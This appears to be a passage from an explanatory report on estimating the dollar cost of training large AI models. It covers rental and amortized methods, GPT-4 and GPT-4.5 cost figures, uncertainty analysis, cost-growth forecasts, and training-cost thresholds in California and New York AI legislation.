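Cottier and colleagues write that about 63% of the computation for BLOOM went into smaller models. The five smaller versions that BigScience released can't account for this, since by the six-operation rule, training all five took only 7% as much computation as training BLOOM itself. Most of the remainder must have been experiments, including models with 104 billion parameters. *BLOOM* says the training of those models failed irreversibly because of numerical errors.

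The GPU-hours for LLaMA and for the models that Morrison and colleagues studied imply multiples of about six, above the range of 1.2 to 4.

### Staff and data

A rental price covers the people who run the data centre but not the researchers who design the model. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of research and engineering staff for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost when equity was counted as part of their pay, and 19% to 33% when it was not. With equity included, computing hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total and energy only 2% to 6%.

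These percentages depend on guesses about how much each person worked on the model. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues counted 284 contributors. They assumed that each spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on it, with a median of 20%, and that a full-time employee cost a median of $330,000 a year. At the medians, staff would cost:

284 × 0.20 × $330,000 ≈ $19 million a year

At 80%, the same people would cost $75 million a year. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, but Cottier and colleagues think this is unusually high. Google's own chips cost it less than Nvidia's would, and the Gemini paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

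Computing costs have probably grown relative to staff costs since then. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2026 that many companies building large models spend about ten times as much on GPUs as on employees, which would make staff about 9% of the two combined. That comparison covers whole companies, including the chips they use to serve customers, so the 9% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 29% to 49%.

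Both methods also leave out the cost of acquiring training data. This cost was probably small for A100 models trained mostly on free public text, but licensing data or paying people to write and rate answers can add a lot.

### GPT-4's cost in six senses

The cost of GPT-4 ranges from $40 million to $800 million depending on what it includes.

| What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy, final run | $40 million |
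| Rent, final run | $63 million |
| Amortized hardware, all development | $90 million |
| The same with energy and staff | about $140–190 million |
| Hardware purchase, staff and power for the project | about $500 million |
| Purchase of the whole cluster | $800 million |

The fourth figure comes from dividing $90 million by hardware's share of development costs in the four models (47% to 64%), not from a published estimate.

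SemiAnalysis' account of GPT-4's training is enough to reproduce both the lowest and highest figures. At $30,627 each, including servers and networking, 25,000 A100s cost $766 million to buy. Training probably began around May 2022, when the amortized cost was $0.69 per A100-hour, so 54 million to 60 million hours cost $37 million to $41 million. The estimates by Cottier and colleagues therefore probably depend on the same anonymous sources as the $63 million figure.

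The $500 million estimate is Yafah Edelman's. It includes the full purchase price of the hardware and the company's other spending while it creates the model, because the company needs to have that much money. By this reasoning, even a three-year rental contract is more like a mortgage than a rental, because it lasts for most of the chips' useful life. Hardware makes up about 80% of Edelman's total, staff 18% and power 2%.

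Edelman's total for the project is lower than what Cottier and colleagues estimate for the hardware alone. Both assume $15,000 per A100, but they differ on the cost of the rest of the cluster. Edelman assumes that the chips are about 70% of the hardware cost, which gives $536 million for 25,000 A100s. Cottier and colleagues' factors of 1.66 and 1.23 put the chips' share at only 49%.

Counting the whole cluster toward GPT-4's cost is arguably too much, because OpenAI and Microsoft could use it again for later models or for serving customers. If developing GPT-4 took up half of the chips' useful life, only half of their price should count. But the company still had to raise the full amount before it knew whether the model would succeed.

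### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

Epoch AI has compared the cost of final runs with a whole company's spending. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users). They also listed $1 billion for research computing, spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes that this was half of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing, which brings the total to $2 billion for research and $5 billion for research and training together.

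Only a small part of the $5 billion went into the final runs of models that OpenAI released. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

This is about 8% of the $5 billion. Adding similar midpoints for GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, at 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, brings the total to about $435 million. By these estimates, OpenAI spent roughly eleven times as much on research and training as on these final runs. Even with the highest value of every range, the three runs total $1.4 billion, or 28% of the $5 billion.

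That ratio is far above the multiplier of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues use, but their multiplier covers work on one model, while the $5 billion includes research for later models and projects that OpenAI never released. Spending on experiments may also have grown since GPT-4. Multiplying an A100-era estimate by eleven would therefore be a mistake, though one clearly can't infer a company's total budget from the cost of its released models.

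The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter of that year are projections. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research. Epoch AI considers the totals roughly right because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and was losing a lot of money.

### When a rental price is the better measure

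Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortized method for leading models when enough information is available. Its weakness is that it needs many inputs, including a purchase price, a training date, a depreciation rate and an electricity price. A rental-price estimate needs only the hours and one public price, which any reader can check.

Rental prices are also the natural measure of cost for a developer that rents its computing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing in 2024, so its computing expenses were cloud bills. But SemiAnalysis warns that two clouds with the same price per GPU-hour can have very different total costs once a customer counts everything else that training requires.

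For a developer that owns its chips, rent can measure the opportunity cost of using them. If another company would have paid $1.50 an hour for an A100, training on it costs the owner that income, minus any expenses of renting it out, even if the chip has lost most of its book value. The argument for using rent is strong for Microsoft or Google, which already rent out chips, and weaker for a developer that would have to find customers first.

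GPU owners also use rental prices to estimate what they saved. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page multiplies the hours that researchers used on the university's own GPUs by public on-demand cloud rates. It reports 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date and $2.7 million in avoided cloud costs, or about $3.33 an hour. The university calls this an estimate, partly because its records don't show which kind of GPU each job used. The estimate is probably too high, since researchers paying list price would probably have used fewer hours or looked for a discount.

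For a cluster the developer owns, an estimator can give both a rental and an amortized figure. LLaMA-65B's 1.02 million A100-hours would cost about $1.5 million at the rental price of $1.50 an hour in Patel's survey. The amortized formula gives $0.59 an hour for a run that started in December 2022, or $0.6 million in total. Meta's true cost was probably between the two, because the lower figure leaves out the building, interest and idle time, while the higher one includes a rental provider's profit, which Meta didn't have to pay.

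## Which assumptions change the estimate most

The assumption that matters most in a cost estimate depends on what the developer disclosed. An invented training run makes the effects easy to compare, because each input can change while the others stay fixed. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, using A100s that run at 40% utilization and rent for $1.50 an hour:

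6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP

9 × 10²³ ÷ (312 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 2.0 million A100-hours

2.0 million × $1.50 ≈ $3.0 million

### Utilization and price

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilization for large training runs. Patel and Wong assumed a price of $1.00 per A100-hour for GPT-4, while AWS's list price was $4.10 until 2025.

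| Utilization | A100-hours | At $1.00 | At $1.50 | At $4.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | $6.6 million |
| 40% | 2.0 million | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $8.2 million |
| 30% | 2.7 million | $2.7 million | $4.0 million | $11.0 million |

Lowering utilization from 50% to 30% raises the estimated cost by a factor of 1.7. Increasing the rental price from $1.00 to $4.10 raises it by a factor of 4.1. Together, the two changes raise it by a factor of 6.8, from $1.6 million to $11.0 million.

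Price seems to matter far more than utilization, but much of its range comes from mixing different kinds of price. For what a large customer paid between 2021 and early 2023, the range narrows to about $1.40 to $2.50 an hour, a factor of 1.8, which is hardly more than the factor for utilization. The utilization range may also be too narrow for a less experienced team. At 20% utilization and $1.50 an hour, the run would cost $6.0 million.

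### Why the errors multiply

The whole estimate is a single product:

cost = training compute × price per hour ÷ (peak throughput × utilization × 3,600)

An input that is wrong by some factor makes the cost estimate wrong by the same factor, whatever the other inputs are. Small disagreements about several inputs can compound quickly, which is partly why published estimates for GPT-3 range from about $0.5 million to $12 million.

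If the $3.0 million estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the range is $1 million to $9 million. A logarithmic scale suits this kind of error because equal distances on it represent equal ratios. On an ordinary scale, $9 million is three times as far from the estimate as $1 million is. Writing the range as "$3 million plus or minus $6 million" would include negative costs.

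The midpoint between $1.6 million and $11.0 million is $6.3 million on a linear scale and $4.2 million on a logarithmic one. The central estimate of $3.0 million is lower than both because it uses a rental price of $1.50 per A100-hour, which is much closer to the low price of $1.00 than to the high price of $4.10.

The full range from $1.6 million to $11.0 million exaggerates the likely error, since utilization and price would both have to be at their extremes. Suppose each range is a 90% interval, meaning that it has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the two errors are independent. The width of the combined interval then comes from adding the squares of the logarithms:

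√((ln 1.67)² + (ln 4.1)²) ≈ 1.50, and e^1.50 ≈ 4.5

The cost then has a 90% interval of about $2.0 million to $8.9 million, with the upper end 4.5 times the lower end instead of 6.8 times. Price accounts for 88% of the combined variance. Halving the uncertainty about utilization would hardly narrow the interval, so it would help an estimator more to find out what kind of price the developer paid.

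### When the training compute is uncertain

The example so far has assumed that the number of operations is known. The table shows how the $3.0 million estimate changes when other facts are missing. Each row changes one assumption from the central case, except that changing the chip also changes the price.

| What is unknown | Range | Cost | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | $2.4–4.0 million | 1.7 |
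| Price, when its kind is known | $1.40 to $2.50 | $2.8–5.0 million | 1.8 |
| Price of any kind | $1.00 to $4.10 | $2.0–8.2 million | 4.1 |
| Chip | H100 at $2.00 to V100 at $1.50 | $1.3–7.5 million | 5.9 |
| Active parameters | 15 billion to 100 billion | $0.45–3.0 million | 6.7 |
| Tokens | 170 billion to 2.9 trillion | $0.34–5.8 million | 17 |

The range of tokens comes from models of the A100 period. GPT-3 trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Llama 2 70B on 29. Knowing a model's release date narrows the range a great deal, because developers trained on much more text after the Chinchilla results of 2022. For a 100-billion-parameter model from 2023, 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens would be reasonable, which gives a training cost of $4.0 million to $6.0 million.

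The lower figure for active parameters applies GPT-4's reported proportions, with about 15% of the parameters active for each token.

A model's release date also narrows down which chip the developer used. H100s were not available in 2021, and few developers would have started a run of this size on V100s in 2024.

### How the ranking depends on what is known

If the developer publishes the A100-hours, as Meta did for LLaMA, the only uncertainties left are the price and possibly what the hours include.

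A run's cost can be clear even when its training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for one week on a single V100. Its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's Tensor Cores, which could change the estimated computation by a factor of four. Either way, renting the chip for those 168 hours at $1.50 an hour would cost $252.

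The best method for estimating computation may not be the best one for estimating cost. When there is enough information, Epoch AI prefers to estimate computation by counting operations from the model's design and data, because working from the hardware usually means assuming a utilization. A cost estimate requires that assumption when it starts from operations, because they have to be converted to hours.

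For closed models, outsiders have to guess the hours as well as the price. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price. If these inputs are independent, the chip-hours vary by a factor of 3.0 between those percentiles and the price by a factor of 2, so the hours account for about 72% of the variance in the cost.

The hours are probably even more uncertain relative to the price for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Its 90% interval for the price is only $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, which gives a cost of $467 million to $541 million. Epoch AI estimated the hours from what is known about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI increased the training. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.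 If the hours were off by up to a factor of two, the cost could be between about $245 million and $980 million.

Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by how uncertain they are. Its 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its training compute is estimated from secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. The factor of 31 shouldn't be applied to SemiAnalysis' $63 million cost estimate, which would give a range of $2 million to $2 billion. The grade describes the least certain of three quantities (training compute, parameters and dataset size), and the cost depends more directly on the reported number of chips and days.

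Errors in a guess about a closed model can also partly cancel. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov then revised an earlier guess about the Claude Opus 4 models:

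| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute by 6ND | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware | about 50,000 H100s | about 25,000 H100s |

The estimated computation fell by a factor of four, but the hardware needed fell only by half, because the revised estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at half the speed of 8-bit. If the rental price and length of run stay the same, the cost also halves. The revised figures are still guesses, since Anthropic has disclosed only an upper limit for most of its models, not the computation for each one.

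### Simulating the error

With more than two or three uncertain inputs, a simulation is easier than a table. Cottier and colleagues used one to find the uncertainty in their amortized cost estimates:

1. They gave each input a range based on the data they had. For the cost of a whole server relative to its chips, they had calculated three values between 1.54 and 1.69, and they widened this to a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.1.
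2. They drew random values for every input. Most came from log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Utilization and the depreciation rate came from ordinary bell curves.
3. They put each set of values into the cost formula and repeated this many times.
4. They divided the results by their median, so that the spread shows relative error and can apply to any model.

For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For models trained on Google's own chips, the interval is wider, at 0.2 to 5 times, because Google doesn't sell those chips, so their cost also has to be estimated. The up-front cost of buying GPU hardware is more certain, at 0.5 to 2 times, because it doesn't depend on how long the run took.

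Chip-hours and chip prices influenced the GPU estimates most. Cottier and colleagues consider the chip-hours accurate to within a factor of three and the prices to within a factor of two. These two uncertainties explain almost the whole interval. Combining them as independent errors gives a range of 0.27 to 3.7 times the central estimate.

For the hypothetical run, the amortized formula gives about $1.1 million at the January 2023 rate of $0.57 per A100-hour. The simulated interval would be roughly $0.3 million to $4.6 million, which includes the rental estimate of $3.0 million. If the developer reported its hours, this interval is too wide because the factor-of-three uncertainty in chip-hours no longer applies.

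The depreciation rate matters much less. Its 90% interval is 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. The higher rate raised Cottier and colleagues' estimates by 10% on average, and the lower rate reduced them by 15%. They also tried an extreme rate of 0.3, based on a claim that single GPUs had become a thousand times faster at running trained models in ten years, which raised the estimates by 30%.

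The effect of the assumed rate depends on the age of the chips. Compared with the usual rate of 0.14, the slow rate lowers the estimated hardware cost for one-year-old chips by 22%, and the fast rate raises it by 17%. For three-year-old chips, the change in their starting value roughly cancels this effect, so the estimate is 6% lower at the slow rate and 2% lower at the fast rate. Estimates based on rental prices don't require choosing a rate.

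Changing the assumed dates had a similarly small effect. Estimated costs fell by 4% when Cottier and colleagues allowed more time for the hardware to lose value before training, and rose by 10% when they allowed less.

Combining the extreme values of every input can exaggerate the uncertainty in a cost estimate. In an earlier simulation for Epoch AI, published in 2023, Cottier varied the hardware price, the training compute and the useful life of the chips by a factor of two either way, and utilization from 10% to 60% around a central 35%. With every input at its most expensive value, the cost would be 28 times the central estimate, but the 90% interval across 10,000 random samples was 0.2 to 5 times that estimate.

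*Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training AI models, uses a simulation to attribute about 66% of its uncertainty to the operation count, 27% to hardware and 7% to the electricity grid. It assumed errors of 30%, 20% and 10% for the three. Squaring each error and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 64%, 29% and 7%, so the published ranking follows almost entirely from the assumed errors. The ranking may well be right, but the simulation adds little evidence for it.

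### Errors shared by many estimates

These intervals describe one model at a time. An estimator who prices many models usually applies the same rule to all of them, so a mistake in the rule shifts every result in the same direction. If the estimator assumes 40% utilization for ten models whose real utilization was 32%, all ten costs are a fifth too low, but the ratios between them are still correct.

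Averaging more models doesn't remove an error that they all share. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates what two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on their final runs. To allow for shared errors, Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 draws, each using one utilization and one hourly price for all the models, because they thought these inputs depended mostly on the market and the period. For the initial training on text, the 10th and 90th percentiles were 15% and 35% for utilization, and $1.50 and $3.00 for the hourly price.

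Whether models share draws or have independent ones makes a large difference to their total cost. With those ranges, the cost of a single model varies by a factor of 3.0 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The total for ten equally expensive models varies by the same factor if the draws are shared, but by a factor of only about 1.4 if they are independent, because the errors offset each other.

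Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research and training compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's. If the true hourly price was higher than they assumed, both percentages should be higher by the same factor, and MiniMax's would still be almost twice Z.ai's. Errors specific to one model, however, can change that ratio. Their 90% interval for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 is $5 million to $51 million, and leaving out the Hailuo models reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2%. The difference between the companies therefore depends heavily on one poorly documented family of models.

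Cottier trusted his growth rates more than his dollar figures because a mistake in utilization or chip lifetime doesn't affect a growth rate if it changes every estimate by the same factor. An error that varies between models does affect it. The hourly price implied by Stanford HAI's estimates, for example, differs between Llama 2 and GPT-4.

Checking estimates against known costs can reveal an error common to all the estimates, provided the known costs are typical. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adjusts its hardware estimates for private discounts, using the discount that best matched reported costs. Most of those reported costs are for public-sector machines, so the adjustment could be wrong for every company in the dataset. The study's 90% interval is about a factor of three in either direction.

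Agreement between two methods can be misleading when both depend on the same assumption. Epoch AI's rental and hardware-based estimates for Grok 4 are both $490 million, but they rely on the same account of how much computing the run used, so an error in that account would make both estimates wrong.

### What to report with an estimate

The European Commission (2025) already asks developers for something similar when they estimate training compute. An annex to its guidelines covers what to count and distinguishes a hardware-based method from one based on the model's architecture. PPC Land reports that either method has to be accurate to within 30%. For the invented run, a 30% error in the amount of computation would put the cost between $2.1 million and $3.9 million, if utilization and price were known. A developer can reach that accuracy because it has its own records, but an outsider studying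 a closed model usually can't. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* discusses the need for standardised methods.

No equivalent standard exists for dollar estimates, but most of the confusion about published figures would disappear if each one came with:

- the chip-hours, and whether the developer reported them or the estimator calculated them
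- the chip, including its memory size, and the number format
- the utilization, the peak it refers to, and whether it counts repeated work
- the hourly price, with its source, date and kind (list, committed, spot or survey)
- the scope, such as the final run only or all development
- a range, with the inputs that produced it

For the invented run, a complete statement could be as short as this:

The final training run took about 2.0 million A100-hours on 80-gigabyte chips, based on 9 × 10²³ FLOP and assuming 40% utilization of the 16-bit peak and no repeated work. Renting the chips would have cost about $3.0 million at $1.50 an hour, a January 2023 survey price for large clusters. The cost falls to $2.2 million at 50% utilization and $1.40 an hour, and rises to $6.7 million at 30% utilization and $2.50 an hour. These figures exclude experiments, staff and data.

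## Cost trends, forecasts and legal thresholds built on these estimates

Forecasters use estimates of training costs to predict how expensive the largest future runs will be, and lawmakers have used them to decide which models to regulate. Forecasts depend mainly on how fast costs grow, but applying a legal threshold requires the cost of one particular model, which is harder to estimate than the growth rate.

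### Growth from 2009 to 2022

Cottier's January 2023 study for Epoch AI covered 124 machine learning systems released between 2009 and 2022. The cost of the final training run grew roughly threefold a year, or by about 0.49 orders of magnitude (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56).

The study didn't use rental prices. Only 78 of the 124 publications named their hardware, but estimates of training compute were available for every system, so Cottier divided them by the computation a dollar of hardware would do over its working life:

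cost = training compute ÷ (FLOP/s per dollar × utilization × seconds in use)

The estimates used a fixed utilization (35%) and working life (two years). They took FLOP/s per dollar from a trend across 470 GPUs, in which it doubled about every 2.5 years, so a system's release date was enough to price its computation. The result for GPT-3 was $700,000, which implies about 20 billion FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. Using the V100's own price raised the estimate to $1.1 million, because Nvidia charges more for the same speed in a data-centre chip than in a gaming card.

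An A100 bought for $15,000 and used for two years costs $0.86 an hour, compared with $1.50 in Patel's survey. The dollar figures are therefore low, though the fixed assumptions don't affect the growth rate.

Training compute grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and hardware became cheaper by 0.12, so costs would be expected to grow by 0.58, which is close to the estimated rate. Cottier's regression gave 0.51 on a somewhat different set of systems. A second regression, which used the actual prices of the Nvidia chips behind 48 of the systems, gave 0.44. The headline figure of 0.49 is a weighted mixture of the two regressions.

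Training costs grew much more slowly among the 25 largest systems since late 2015, by 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 1.6 times) a year. Expensive early outliers explain much of the slower growth. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program from 2017, cost an estimated $1.5 million to train, and no system in the dataset cost more for about four years.

Cottier then asked when a single run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021.

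| Starting cost | Growth, orders of magnitude a year | Year the cost reaches $233 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $3.27 million in mid-2022, the highest in the dataset | 0.49 | 2032 |
| $200 million in 2025, Cottier's own impression | 0.3 | 2036 |
| $380 million in 2025, after weighing other evidence and views | 0.2 | 2040 |

Extending the historical trend gives about $60 million for the start of 2025. Cottier raised the figure to $380 million to correct for likely biases in the estimates, and acknowledged that the adjustment was partly based on intuition. His 90% interval was $55 million to $1.5 billion.

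The adjustment improved the forecast. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the midpoints of Epoch AI's later ranges imply a rental cost of about $390 million for its final training run. The near-exact match is partly luck, because Cottier was forecasting hardware cost and the later figure includes a cloud provider's profit.

### Why two methods agree on growth

Cottier and colleagues (2024) looked only at models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, and measured cost growth since 2016 in several ways.

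| Cost measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0–2.9 |
| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4–3.7 |
| Rent | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.1 |
| Purchase of the hardware | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.0 |

Cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice the amortized costs on average, but the two grew at almost the same rate. Both methods multiply the same chip-hours by a price per hour, so the growth rates would differ only if the ratio between the two prices changed over time.

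For a single type of chip, the ratio of rent to amortized cost changes over time. Three years' rent for an A100 rose from 1.3 times its amortized cost in 2020 to 5.4 times in 2026. But developers of leading models move to new chips every few years, which brings the ratio back down. If costs based on rent grew 2.5 times a year and amortized costs grew 2.4 times, the average ratio would rise by about 40% over eight years, but the difference between the two rates isn't statistically significant.

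The agreement between the two growth rates gives some confidence in the prices, but not in the chip-hours, which both use. If outsiders increasingly overestimated the hours of recent models, both rates would be too high. The choice of models also affects the growth rate more than the choice of method does, since leaving out models trained on Google's chips raises the amortized rate from 2.4 to 3.0.

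### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues extended the amortized trend from GPT-4, which cost $40 million in March 2023, to the start of 2027:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" concludes that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about a billion dollars to train by 2027. The 90% interval for the growth rate alone gives a range of roughly $560 million to $2.3 billion.

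The trend reaches $1 billion sooner when costs are estimated from rental prices. Starting from Stanford HAI's estimate of $78 million for GPT-4 and growing 2.5 times a year, it passes $1 billion around the end of 2025 and reaches $2.5 billion at the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested an earlier date in an April 2024 interview cited by Cottier and colleagues. He said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

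The older forecast gives nearly the same figure for 2027, despite assuming much slower growth. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, $380 million in early 2025 grows to about $955 million two years later.

Epoch AI's estimates for two models from 2025 allow a partial test.

| Model | Release | Rent on the trend from GPT-4 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $470 million | about $390 million |
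| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $660 million | $490 million |

The two estimates are 17% and 25% below the trend, but each is uncertain by more than that. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the rental cost of the most expensive run grew by a factor of about 2.2 per year. At that pace, it would reach about $1.6 billion at the start of 2027. Rental estimates are usually about twice amortized ones, so the amortized cost would be about $0.8 billion, slightly below the forecast.

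Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's data analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, both faster than the cost of final training runs grew up to 2023. But company totals also include experiments and running models for customers, so they don't establish that any single run cost a billion dollars.

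Training runs for most of Anthropic's own models almost certainly cost less than $1 billion. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) put most Claude models released that year below 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 223 million A100-equivalent hours, or $334 million at $1.50 an hour. On H100s it takes about 70 million hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. At that H100 price, the run would cost $1 billion only if utilization were below 6%.

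A billion dollars would pay for about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the same assumptions. Some Claude models may be closer to this amount, because Kaplan's statement covers most of them, not all. In the LessWrong discussion that backslashN started, Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. He uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5.0, which would cost about $420 million. For a larger run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, he guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about $2.1 billion at the H100 price. On these guesses, Anthropic's first billion-dollar run would come slightly too late to meet the forecast.

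OpenAI, Google or xAI may have spent more than Anthropic on a single run. The forecast looks about right in scale, but the 2025 estimates and Anthropic's disclosure don't confirm that anyone reached a billion dollars by December 2026.

### Estimates that were too high

Kaplan also says that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov, for example, cut his guess for the Opus 4 models fourfold. He had based it partly on what Anthropic charges for using the models and the profit margin it probably earns, and he now thinks the utilization he assumed for running them was too high.

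Estimates for open models tend to err in the opposite direction. Assuming the usual 40% utilization gave too few chip-hours for BLOOM, Apertus and LLaDA. For a closed model, an outsider might therefore overestimate the number of operations and underestimate the hours each one takes, and the two errors would partly cancel in the cost estimate.

Reinforcement learning could raise the cost of the Claude runs above these figures. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its count includes training after the initial stage. Chips that generate attempts for a model to learn from often run at low utilization, so the same 10²⁶ FLOP could take well over 70 million H100-hours.

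### Dollar tests in California and New York

A few US state laws and bills base a legal test on rental-price estimates of training cost. The first to attract wide attention was California's SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and later signed a narrower one, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

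New York's legislature passed a similar test in June 2025 as part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes two dollar thresholds, one for the model and one for the developer's total spending on training such models. JD Supra describes a third, much lower threshold of $5 million for distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, the act defined compute cost as the published market price of cloud computing, as reasonably assessed by whoever did the training.

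| Law | Which models | Which developers face the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | Developers of those models |
| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million, or distilled for over $5 million | Over $100 million in total compute costs |
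| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |

New York's dollar tests never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with the tests still in it, but she and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace them, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that the amending bill was introduced on 8 January 2026 and signed on 27 March. The new revenue threshold matches California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law keeps its limit of 10²⁶ operations and applies from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

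The operations threshold in SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, covers initial training as well as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. In New York, a developer can qualify before finishing a run, because the amendment published by the New York State Senate includes anyone who has started training and intends to use enough computing power.

Illinois has since enacted its own law on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

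### How a dollar threshold moves

If a law's only test were whether training cost more than $100 million, a change in rental prices could decide whether it covered a model. AWS's list price fell from $4.10 to $2.74 per A100-hour on 1 June 2025. A run of 30 million A100-hours would have cost $123 million at the old price and $82 million at the new one, so the law would have covered the model only at the old price.

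Rising rents have the opposite effect. A run of 50 million H100-hours would have cost $85 million at the one-year contract price of October 2025 and $118 million at the price of March 2026. SB 1047 would have used prices from the start of training, so price changes partway through a run would not have affected its status, but two identical runs begun five months apart could still have fallen on different sides of the threshold.

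The kind of price matters as much as the date. In July 2026, AWS's three-year price was $1.17 per A100-hour. At that price, the 30 million hours would cost only $35 million. Both bills specified cloud market prices, which prevented a developer from using the much lower amortized cost of its own chips. But AWS publishes both its list price and its three-year price, and a developer near the threshold would have had a clear reason to choose the lower one.

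The next table converts $100 million into training compute at 40% utilization.

| Chip and price per hour | Chip-hours for $100 million | Training compute for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 at $4.10 | 24 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| A100 at $2.74 | 36 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| A100 at $1.50 | 67 million | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H100 at $2.35 | 43 million | 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H100 at $1.70 | 59 million | 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

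Every figure in the last column is below 10²⁶, so at these prices any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would also have cost more than $100 million. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required a model to exceed both limits, so the dollar limit would not have excluded any model that exceeded the compute limit.

The dollar limit starts to matter when a dollar buys more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 40% utilization, this happens when an A100 rents for less than $0.45 an hour or an H100 for less than $1.42. The lowest one-year H100 contracts were just above that level in October 2025, at $1.45, before rents rose again. Below these prices, a model could exceed 10²⁶ operations and still be exempt because its training cost was under the dollar limit. If FLOP per dollar then kept pace with the historical improvement in GPU price-performance, $100 million would buy 25 times as much computation after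 ten years.

### Dollars, operations or revenue

Supporters of a dollar test can argue that that drift is its purpose. As hardware gets cheaper, training runs of 10²⁶ operations gradually become affordable for startups and universities. At the historical rate of improvement, a $140 million run would cost about $28 million after five years. A dollar limit would exempt a small developer that could afford the training but not a large compliance department.

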